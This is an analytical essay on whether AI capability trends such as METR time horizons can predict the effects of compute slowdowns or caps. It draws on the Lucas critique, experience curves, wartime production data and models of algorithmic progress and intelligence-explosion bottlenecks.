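Economists debated this question in the 1970s. Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, illustrated it with American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. If it is still far from the target on the fourth down and deep in its own half, it usually kicks the ball away, or punts. Sargent imagined an observer who notices that the Houston Oilers punt on almost every such fourth down, whoever they are playing. The observer can safely predict another punt next Sunday without understanding the game. But if the league gave teams six downs instead of four, Houston would no longer have a reason to punt on the fourth, and the prediction would fail despite the nearly perfect record behind it.

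Robert Lucas made the original argument, which economists call the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Large statistical models of the economy had forecast well in the short term, so economists also used them to compare policies that no government had tried. Some of the models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting higher inflation. Lucas objected that the models' equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. A new policy changes those expectations, so the equations change too.

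Household spending was one of his examples. Suppose that households spend 90% of any change in income that they expect to last, and none of a temporary gain. If lasting changes account for a third of the past variation in income, a statistician who compares income with spending will find that households spend about 30 cents of every extra dollar. That figure predicts next year's spending well as long as incomes keep varying as they did before. But a finance minister who used it to predict the effect of a permanent tax cut would be wrong by a factor of three. (The numbers here are only illustrative.)

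Lucas attributed the good forecasting record to forecasters repeatedly re-estimating their equations and shifting them up or down after recent errors. This kept the next forecast accurate even while the underlying relations drifted, so the accuracy was not evidence that those relations would hold after a change of policy.

The critique applies much more to capability trends than to scaling laws. Hoffmann's equation predicts a network's loss, which doesn't depend on what anyone expects the government to do. A capability trend also depends on how much companies spend, what research they choose and how they expect rivals and regulators to behave, and a new policy could change all of these. It's hard to guess even the direction of the change. A company facing a limit on compute might put more effort into better methods, or its investors might lose interest, leaving it less money for both compute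 and research.

### Two explanations for one falling line

A trend can be a poor guide to the effects of an intervention even if nobody changes their behaviour, because two different causes may fit the same data. Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in the costs of manufactured goods.

In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage with every doubling of the total number built. This pattern, called an experience curve or Wright's law, holds for many other products. Moore's law originally referred to the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. The literature on technology costs uses the term more generally to mean that cost falls by a constant percentage every year.

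The experience curve and Moore's law seem to have opposite implications for policy. If the experience curve describes a cause, a government can make a product cheaper sooner by buying more of it. Under Moore's law, buying more makes no difference. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) describes Moore's law as a claim that progress is "inexorable", because cost depends on time and not on anything people control.

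Yet the same data will often fit both. Write c for unit cost and Z for cumulative production, the total made so far. The experience curve is

c = k × Z^(−b)

where k and b are constants. Now suppose that cumulative production has grown exponentially at a rate r:

Z = Z₀ × e^(rt)

Substituting this into the experience curve gives

c = k × Z₀^(−b) × e^(−brt)

The last expression is Moore's law, with cost falling exponentially at the rate b × r, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Conversely, if cost falls at a steady rate m for reasons unrelated to production, and production happens to grow at a steady rate r, a plot of cost against cumulative production will show a perfect experience curve with an exponent of m/r.

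*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that the logarithm of the price of solar panels fell by an average of 0.121 a year, while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. The ratio of these two rates is 0.38, which is also the exponent found by fitting the experience curve directly. An exponent of 0.38 means that the price fell by about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, but it doesn't show that the production caused the fall.

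### Testing the two on past forecasts

One way to try to settle the matter is to check which rule forecasts better. Nagy and colleagues did this for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. For every year in the record, they fitted each rule to the earlier data only, forecast the costs in later years and compared the forecasts with the real costs, a method called hindcasting.

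The experience curve forecast best, but Moore's law did almost as well, and even at long horizons the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the rules. The two rules performed similarly for the reason Sahal had given. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, and the database had too few exceptions to distinguish the rules.

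Nagy and colleagues also tried a rule in which cost depends on both time and cumulative production. It fitted the past well, but its forecasting errors were large and erratic, so they dropped it from the comparison. When two inputs rise together, a fit can attribute nearly all of the change in cost to either one and match the past equally well, so small accidents in the data determine how much is attributed to each.

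Lafond and colleagues explained that even booms and slumps don't help much, because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out changes in yearly output. For geothermal electricity, the growth rate of production typically varied by about 12 percentage points from year to year, but that of cumulative production varied by only about 1.3. They repeated the forecasting test on 51 technologies and gave the experience curve a considerable advantage by basing its forecasts on the true figures for future production. It still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

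They concluded that Moore's law forecasts business as usual just as well as the experience curve, and is more convenient because it depends only on time. The experience curve is useful for policy, provided that experience does cause costs to fall. The evidence on that is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Magee and others, in which costs fell exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially. This supports time as the better variable. But Nagy and colleagues cite long records of information technology in which progress sped up, and suspect that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over short periods.

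### When lower prices cause higher production

The causation may also run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a small model by the economist William Nordhaus to show how misleading this can be. In the model, cost falls at a rate a for outside reasons, and experience lowers it further with an exponent b. Demand grows at a rate d of its own accord and also rises by ε per cent for every 1% fall in price. An analyst who fits an ordinary experience curve to the results doesn't recover −b. The fitted exponent is

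−(a + bd) / (aε + d)

Suppose that experience has no effect on cost, so b = 0. Cost falls 5% a year for outside reasons, and demand independently grows 5% a year. If ε = 1, production grows about 10% a year, and the fitted exponent is −0.5. The fit suggests that each doubling of production cuts cost by 29%, although the true effect is zero. If a government subsidised the product to increase production, its cost would not fall any faster.

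To measure the effect of experience, researchers therefore need a period when production changed for reasons other than price and did not simply grow exponentially.

### American factories in the Second World War

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found such a period in American military production between 1940 and 1945. US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the country made about two-thirds of both sides' equipment. Demand depended on events at the front. In 1940 the government's twelve criteria for placing contracts included price. In March 1942 it replaced them with three, in order of priority: speed of delivery, keeping the best factories free for the most difficult work, and choosing firms that needed the least additional machinery. An army review board wrote in 1943 that the criterion in war was victory rather than low costs.

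Price still had some influence. An efficient supplier could hope for more orders, and the armed forces may have preferred the cheaper of two similar aircraft. Lafond and colleagues argue that this influence was small, because most factories were already working near full capacity and the military needed bombers, fighters, ships and lorries at the same time.

Production was also far from exponential. Ford started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month in September and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour per car kept falling more or less throughout. A drop in output like this lets researchers tell the two explanations apart. When a factory slows down, its cumulative production grows more slowly, so gains from experience should slow too, while gains that come with time should continue at the old pace.

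The researchers assembled three sets of data:

- monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, 124 of them for aircraft, with the rest for ships and for vehicles from Ford's archives
- early and late unit costs for 523 products, which they got by matching a published record of wartime output with a formerly classified handbook from the National Archives
- monthly price indices for contracts placed by the branches of the War Department

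Some factories had made similar products before the war, so for the unit costs and contract prices, the researchers used historical statistics to estimate the factories' earlier experience. American firms had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so for each fighter model the researchers added 20% of its wartime output as prior experience.

They then estimated how changes in cost depended on changes in experience:

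Δlog c = α + β × Δlog Z + γ × Δlog Q + error

Here Δ means the change from one month to the next, and Q is that month's output. The constant α is the change in cost that would occur even if experience and output stayed the same, so it measures the time trend. The coefficient β is an elasticity, the percentage change in cost for a 1% increase in experience. The coefficient γ measures any advantage from producing at a faster rate, and it was negligible. The researchers used changes because the levels of two series that drift over the same period can look closely related even when they aren't. The second dataset has only two cost figures per product, so they used the change between the two.

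The table shows their main estimates, which leave out the negligible output term. The figures for a doubling of experience follow from the published elasticities.

| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall per doubling of experience | Monthly fall from the time trend | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
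| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Experience and time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs, with some variation between datasets. The version published in the *Journal of Economic History*, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), calls the contributions "roughly similar". A large increase in demand would therefore lower costs sooner, but by much less than an ordinary experience curve suggests. For labour hours, comparing levels and leaving out time raises the estimated saving per doubling from 14% to 20%, which is Wright's original figure.

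The equal split is only approximate. Time and experience were still strongly correlated, at 59% to 86%, though less so than in a well-known study of the chemical industry, where every correlation was above 90%. The contract prices are the weakest evidence. Their main estimate uses only seven series and leaves out the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, whose prices rose. When the researchers allowed each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience on prices disappeared, though with a wide margin of error. The result for labour hours held under the same test. Other assumptions about pre-war experience usually gave time a larger share, but only implausible ones raised it above about 70%. Products also differed widely, so the average doesn't predict how a subsidy would affect any particular product.

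The time trend also reflects things that people can change. In this study, it covers every improvement that did not depend on making more of the product, and people caused many of those improvements. Federal research grew very fast during the war, and the researchers had no monthly figures for it. Factories also installed new machinery, which may be one reason labour hours fell so much faster than total costs. If half of the improvement came with time, extra orders for the product would not have affected that half, but more research or machinery might have.

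### How much the explanation matters

Suppose the cost of a product has been falling 10% a year while cumulative production has doubled every four years. The growth rate of production then halves, so cumulative production eventually doubles every eight years. The forecast for cost depends on what caused the earlier fall. The table shows the yearly fall in cost once cumulative production has settled at its new growth rate, and includes two more extreme cases.

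| Cause of the earlier fall | Production growth halves | Production stops | Production growth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience only | about 5% | 0% | 19% |
| Time only | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Half experience, half time | about 7.5% | 5% | 15% |

All three explanations fit the past equally well, and before the change they give the same forecast.

The effect of a slowdown in production would also appear gradually, because cumulative production includes everything already made and its growth rate would fall slowly. Even if experience were the only cause of falling cost, cost would still be falling by about 7.5% a year after five years and 6.5% after ten. Someone who checked after one year would find a fall of nearly 10% and might wrongly conclude that production did not affect cost.

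### The dispute over AI's straight line

The same disagreement arose over the forecasting model that the AI Futures group published in December 2025. That model ties time horizons to effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress) instead of to the date. One commenter thought this was a mistake. He agreed that the trend would break if people completely stopped investing in AI or if AI massively sped up its own development. But until AI systems could automate coding, he expected a straight line against time to predict better than a model that tried to allow for slower growth in investment.

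His evidence came from semiconductors. He thought a forecaster in 1990 who tied chip progress to investment would have made bad predictions. He plotted transistor counts up to about 2010 against the industry's yearly revenue and investment, and the fit was poor. Cumulative investment fitted much better, but still slightly worse than the calendar year. Another participant gave an example of how hard it would have been to reason from causes. In 1986, researchers demonstrated an early form of the lithography now used for the most advanced chips, but very few forecasters in 1990 would have foreseen how it would develop.

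The reply was a simple question. If a massive change in investment would break the trend, why wouldn't a moderate change bend it?

One explanation for the straight trend line is that many effects push progress above or below it, but they usually roughly cancel out unless one becomes very large. Some steps get harder over time while others get easier, and better chips help engineers design the next generation. Progress may also depend on steps that have to happen in sequence, which extra money can't speed up much. That would explain why the date predicts progress so well.

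This is a reasonable explanation of why a line stays straight when nobody interferes, but it doesn't fully explain what happens when someone does. If several forces have balanced in the past and someone weakens one of them, the line stays straight only if another force grows to compensate. That can happen, for example if researchers with less compute find more efficient methods, but the claim that it will happen needs its own evidence. The slightly better fit against calendar years is not enough, because years and cumulative investment both rose steadily, and Nagy's comparison shows that a small difference in fit means little in that case.

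The years after 2010 might have helped to separate the two. The commenter himself expected cumulative investment to fit better than the calendar over that period, but he thought this was only because companies had invested less once Moore's law was failing. If so, slower progress caused the lower investment, which is Nordhaus's problem again. (Chip makers had also used Moore's law as a target, so even the earlier line was not a record of progress left to itself.)

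Another participant objected that chips and time horizons differ in kind. Chip production follows an experience curve, in which manufacturers become more efficient as they make more units. The AI equivalent would be the cost of producing a token compared with the number of tokens served so far. A time horizon measures what a system can do, so it is more natural to compare it with the scale of the inputs, as in a scaling law.

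This objection considerably weakens the analogy with semiconductors. It also matters for the question about moderate changes, because in training experiments loss rises smoothly as compute falls, and even small cuts have an effect. If time horizons respond to inputs similarly, a moderate slowdown should bend the trend. Those experiments do not show to what extent better methods would offset the reduction in compute.

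### Several curves through the same points

The data don't even establish that the trend line is straight. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results for systems up to GPT-5.2, fitted four shapes to the growth of ability over time. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, it estimated the systems' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. In its model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, with some random variation because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. If ability grows in a straight line, the time horizon therefore grows exponentially.

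All four shapes fitted the data about equally well. The table shows the average date each one predicts for reaching a 50% time horizon of one month of human work, and of 125 years.

| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (speeding up) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off at a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

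For 125 years, the 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic. These intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. A fifth shape, in which ability becomes infinite on some date, could not be tested because the data hardly changed the assumed range of dates.

A METR researcher replied that the reanalysis had left out the earliest systems, and guessed that with data going back to GPT-2, only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit well. After the older systems were added, the reanalysis still found similar scores for all four shapes, although any single smooth curve had trouble fitting a visible bend in the combined data. Newer systems beyond METR's 16-hour limit can't easily be used to choose between the shapes.

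More data might eventually show which of the four curves fits best, but a government still couldn't use that curve to predict the effect of a restriction. The curves give different dates for when a system will reach a given horizon if development continues as before. Their only input is the date, so none of them includes a quantity that a company or government could change.

### Looking for a mechanism

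Sourbut argues in *AI ‘time horizons’ are mostly not about time* that people need to know what produces the METR trend. Knowing the mechanism would help them check whether the trend is plausible and see when it might bend, and would give anyone who wanted to change it some idea of what to act on. Sourbut compares this to replacing Moore's law with the experience curve, which can still give a forecast when production stops growing at its usual rate.

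The proposal builds on a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. A long task consists of many subtasks, and an AI system fails at each with a probability P. Its chance of completing a task with n subtasks is

(1 − P)^n

If each subtask fails with probability P, the chance of completing the whole task falls to one half at about 34 subtasks when P is 2% and at about 69 when P is 1%. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the time horizon, and an exponentially growing horizon means the failure rate is falling exponentially.

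Sourbut's best guess is that training data causes this fall, because a system that has seen many similar subtasks is less likely to fail at the next one. If P is proportional to D^(−q), where D is the amount of relevant data and q is a constant, the horizon grows in proportion to D^q. Developers have increased the data exponentially over time, so the horizon also grows exponentially.

If this is right, developers could speed up or slow down progress in a particular field by changing how much relevant practice their systems get. Practice on software and mathematics would not help much with medical research or robotics. Sourbut also predicts that time horizons will soon grow more slowly than a straight line fitted against time would imply, because developers cannot keep expanding their data and the compute used to generate it at the recent rate.

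Sourbut acknowledges that the argument for data as the cause is incomplete. For instance, it doesn't directly explain why systems do better when they reason for longer. The historical record can't show that data is the cause either, because it has the same flaw as the record for solar panels. Training data and compute both grew exponentially, and methods improved steadily in the same years. A forecaster could put any of the three in place of D and get a similar curve. To isolate the effect of data, researchers would have to vary it while holding compute and methods constant, as Patel and Han did with small models and benchmark scores. Sourbut hopes that someone with the time and the data will study how time horizons depend on each input.

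## What would happen to capabilities if compute growth slowed?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is a first attempt to model how time horizons respond to a developer's compute. It concludes that the two grow in proportion, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. This depends on the disputed assumption that compute for experiments, rather than the number or quality of researchers, limits how fast methods improve. Whether that assumption holds also affects what governments could achieve by deliberately limiting compute.

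### From compute to time horizons

An AI developer uses compute for research in two ways. Training compute, C, goes into the models themselves, and experimental compute, E, goes into trying out new methods. Whitfill and colleagues write A for the gain from better methods, so A × C is effective compute. Their first equation makes the time horizon, Y, a function of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

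They leave the shape of F open. Their second equation, which comes from the economics of growth, describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and λ measures how much extra experiments increase it. β is positive, which means that improvements get harder to find. This is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, because the growth rate of A is then proportional to E^λ / A^β. As methods get better, A^β gets larger, so a developer who uses the same experimental compute every year improves its methods more and more slowly. For methods to improve at a steady rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which gives

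growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth here means the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm. If E's growth changes, A's growth moves to its new level with a half-life of months.

The first equation implies that

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of the developer's research compute, so C and E both grow at the same rate g. Putting the pieces together gives

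growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If the equation is right, γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. Everything in front of g is then a single constant, so the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. In OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, the two rates were nearly the same, so the constant is close to 1. Each tripling of compute went with roughly a tripling of the time horizon.

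The derivation needs all of these assumptions:

- Better methods have the same effect on the horizon as more training compute.
- Experimental compute is the only input to better methods. Researchers, whether human or AI, do not appear in the equation.
- Improvements get harder to find in the regular way that β describes.
- Training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, or any change in the shares has little effect.
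- New compute leads to better models without delay.
- γ stays the same for models much larger than those of 2025.

The second assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more compute. In this model, a developer who suddenly had a million automated researchers but no more chips would not find better methods any sooner. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecasts hold only until such a singularity begins, if it ever does.

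The historical record can't confirm the model, because training data grew exponentially alongside compute. Whitfill and colleagues base their claim that the relation is causal on their equations, not on the two trend lines.

### A worked example

If a developer's compute has been growing fivefold a year, halving its growth rate on a logarithmic scale would reduce that to the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold, a year. Time horizons that had been doubling every 7 months would double every 14 if their growth slowed in proportion. Over two years, they would grow about 3.3-fold instead of 11-fold.

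In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the second equation. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and if hiring continues at that rate while compute slows, progress in methods slows only partly. They estimate that halving the growth of compute would then reduce the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, giving a doubling time of about 13 months. But if the same investors pay for both staff and chips, hiring would probably slow too, and the doubling time would move back towards 14 months.

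The appendix gives labour a weight of 0.67 in research, apparently by mistake, since the paper it cites for the figure, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), estimated 0.67 for compute. With weights of one-third for labour and two-thirds for compute, the reduction is about 47%, and the doubling time is still about 13 months.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

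Researchers can test whether γ is constant without waiting for a slowdown. Developers often release a family of models built with the same methods but in different sizes, so A is constant within the family and only training compute differs. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, all with the same slope.

Whitfill and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave them 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted one slope to all the data but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for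 the starting levels.

The line levelled off for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the largest model got much less text per parameter than the smallest. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used Hoffmann's loss equation to estimate the least compute needed to reach each model's loss. This raised the line's R² to 0.949 and gave a slope of about 0.45, so with unchanged methods, ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. A curve fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972, and it bent downwards.

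This evidence moderately supports the first equation, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive, since it comes from only two model families. It provides no support for the second equation. Models in a family share the same methods, so comparing them can't show whether experimental compute, researchers or something else improves methods.

### Why compute growth may slow

The model is of practical interest mainly if compute growth slows from its past rate. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs rather than more or better chips. Runs longer than about nine months are probably uneconomic, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027.

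A second constraint is construction time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that investors will spend in steps, checking the returns from each before paying for the next, because they won't commit a trillion dollars at once to a technology with uncertain returns. The steps get slower because more compute requires larger construction projects.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
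|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre with its own power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, the stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

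Developers can shorten some of these times. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such a project usually takes one to two years. The growth of single sites also has not slowed so far. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Leading developers' computing power has also grown faster than the world's total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with a fifth of the world's compute and keep quadrupling theirs while the total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that they can't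 grow faster than chip production. Continued fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Demand from paying customers may be a more pressing constraint on research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the number of tokens the world's chips could generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold. A developer short of compute has to choose between serving customers and running experiments, so growth in its research compute could slow even while its total compute keeps growing.

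### Forecasts and OpenAI's newer plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projection, as the press reported it in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep growing at its past rate, and that after 2030 total compute would grow at the rate projected for 2029–2030. On this path, compute grows almost as fast as before until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

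In the forecast, AI systems reach a 50% time horizon of one month of human work in 2033 instead of 2029. At a success rate of 80%, they reach the one-month horizon seven years later than under the extrapolated trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them comes after compute growth slows.

If larger models bring smaller gains, as the bend in the Llama and Qwen data suggests, the delays get longer. With that bend included, a one-week horizon at 50% success is delayed by seven years instead of two. The projected dates may be too late, because measured horizons have recently grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend. The length of the delay is more useful than the dates, but it applies only to one company's plans.

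Those plans have since grown. The press report that Whitfill and colleagues used gave a headline figure of $350 billion. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. By July the figure was $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, and a company presentation from the same month listed about $856 billion for 2026–2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the $856 billion includes infrastructure and may cover more than the February figure.

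A larger total doesn't necessarily remove the slowdown, because the model depends on how fast research compute grows, but the totals also include the compute that serves customers. A press report quoted in Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER* gives OpenAI's spending projections for research alone, which rise from just over $25 billion in 2026 to $121 billion in 2028, are slightly higher in 2029 and fall in 2030. These figures are second-hand, but they illustrate how the model works. Spending grows about 2.2-fold a year until 2028. If chips also become 30% more cost-effective each year, as Epoch AI says they have historically, research compute grows about 2.9-fold a year. With the constant near 1, time horizons would then double about every 8 months. In 2029, when almost all the growth in research compute comes from better chips, the doubling time would lengthen to more than two and a half years.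 So growth in OpenAI's research compute may still slow after 2028, as in the projection the paper used, but from a higher level of compute.

The company may also change the plans again. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI expects revenue of about $840 billion over the same five years, slightly less than it expects to spend on compute and infrastructure alone. The money it raised in March 2026 could run out in 2028, so the spending planned for later years depends on investors who have not yet committed.

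### Could AI researchers take the place of compute?

The main objection to the model is that it leaves out AI labour. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could still put far more research effort into finding better methods. Compute growth could then slow without slowing capability progress much.

Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts from the sceptics' case. Machine learning is an experimental science, experiments need compute, and the easiest discoveries come first. A formula that economists use for production makes this precise:

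R = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the pace of research, K is compute and L is labour, meaning the amount of intellectual work, all measured relative to today. The number ρ describes how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, the pace has a ceiling however much labour is added. At today's level of compute (K = 1), that ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace.

| ρ | Fastest possible progress, relative to today |
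|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 (estimate for US manufacturing) | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No ceiling |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but Davidson thinks AI research is less constrained than those industries. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and they describe adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Davidson finds it implausible that limited compute would cap progress at less than 10 times today's pace, and he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the shortage of compute hardly matters until AI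 labour is around 100,000 times the human contribution.

Still, he gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. The forecasts by Whitfill and colleagues would fail in that case.

Ho and Whitfill reach a more sceptical conclusion using the ratio λ/β from the earlier equation. If AI systems do all the research and better methods let them do more of it, progress accelerates when λ/β is above 1 and fizzles out when it is below 1. Estimates based on the number of published papers are mostly above 1 but very uncertain, while one based on OpenAI's staff and compute is about 0.95. These estimates apply only if all inputs to research grow together. If compute is fixed and only labour grows, each estimate must be multiplied by labour's share, about one-third, which puts them all below 1.

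That calculation assumes that labour can substitute moderately well for compute (ρ = 0), but data on the true degree of substitution are poor. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated it from AI companies' spending and got opposite answers from two versions of its model. Labour can easily replace compute in one version, but hardly at all in the other, which accounts for experiments near the frontier getting larger as models grow.

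The disagreement is largely about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Davidson points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet methods kept improving. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab, who found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This agrees with Gundlach's finding that most of the gain from the Transformer appears only at large scale. Past human research is limited evidence about what a huge number of AI researchers could achieve with small models, but it gives some reason to doubt that small models would be enough.

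AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore lists inference compute as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour, experiments and training. With a fixed stock of chips, a developer who runs more of these systems has fewer chips left for the experiments they design. More recent theory hasn't settled whether inference compute would be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour, but explicitly leaves out the conditions under which a compute shortage could stop the process.

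Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Until someone runs such experiments, the proportional rule is a reasonable estimate only for the period when humans still direct most research.

### Limits on compute

A slowdown could also be deliberate. In July 2026, about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." automated AI development, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter. One such tool is a compute cap, a legal limit on the operations in a training run or on the chips a developer may use.

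A cap on the size of training runs would slow progress much less than a cap on all research compute. Training accounts for only about a tenth of a developer's research compute, according to an estimate that Whitfill and colleagues adopt in an appendix, so the other nine-tenths would remain free for experiments. In their model, time horizons would then grow only because methods improve. With λ/β at 0.95, they would grow at 0.95/1.95 of the earlier rate, or about half as fast, so a doubling time of seven months would become a little over 14 months. Under a cap on all research compute, methods would also improve more and more slowly.

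Any fixed cap on compute allows more capable models over time, since better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose technical governance team studies how governments could enforce international limits on AI, estimated the speed of this reduction in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of capability levels on a widely used index, the paper identified the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. From 2023 to 2025, the compute required fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and about 60-fold by another. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

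The table shows what this would mean for a cap set at 1% of the compute that a particular capability needs today.

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Time until the capability fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of the interval) | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 20-fold (central expectation) | 1.5 years |
| 200-fold (high end) | 10 months |

The estimate is rough. In the full analysis, the yearly improvement ranges from 2-fold at one capability level to about 30,000-fold at another, and the estimates for some levels use only two models. One critic objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or trained on their questions. Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to inference, which this measure doesn't count. But when asked for a forecast, the same critic expected the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model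 to fall about 13-fold in a year, and he agreed that 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress.

Catch-up progress doesn't measure how fast the best models would improve under a cap, because a company catching up can train its model on a stronger model's output and knows that the goal is reachable. If a cap prevented anyone from training stronger models, those advantages would only help companies match what existing models can do. The slower rate at which researchers improve the frontier is a better guide to progress on capabilities that nobody has reached. The high catch-up figures suggest that a cap would have to fall over time to keep existing dangerous capabilities from spreading, but they don't show that frontier progress would continue at a rate near 20-fold a year.

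A fixed threshold also covers more developers as compute gets cheaper. Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, which could make it hard to supervise each one. Developers might evade a cap by splitting a training run across many small sites, a risk MIRI examined in April 2026.

### The overhang argument

Critics of a halt to larger training runs argue that it would only postpone progress. If chips accumulate during the halt, developers can use them all once it ends, which allows a sudden jump in capabilities. This stock of unused hardware is called a compute overhang.

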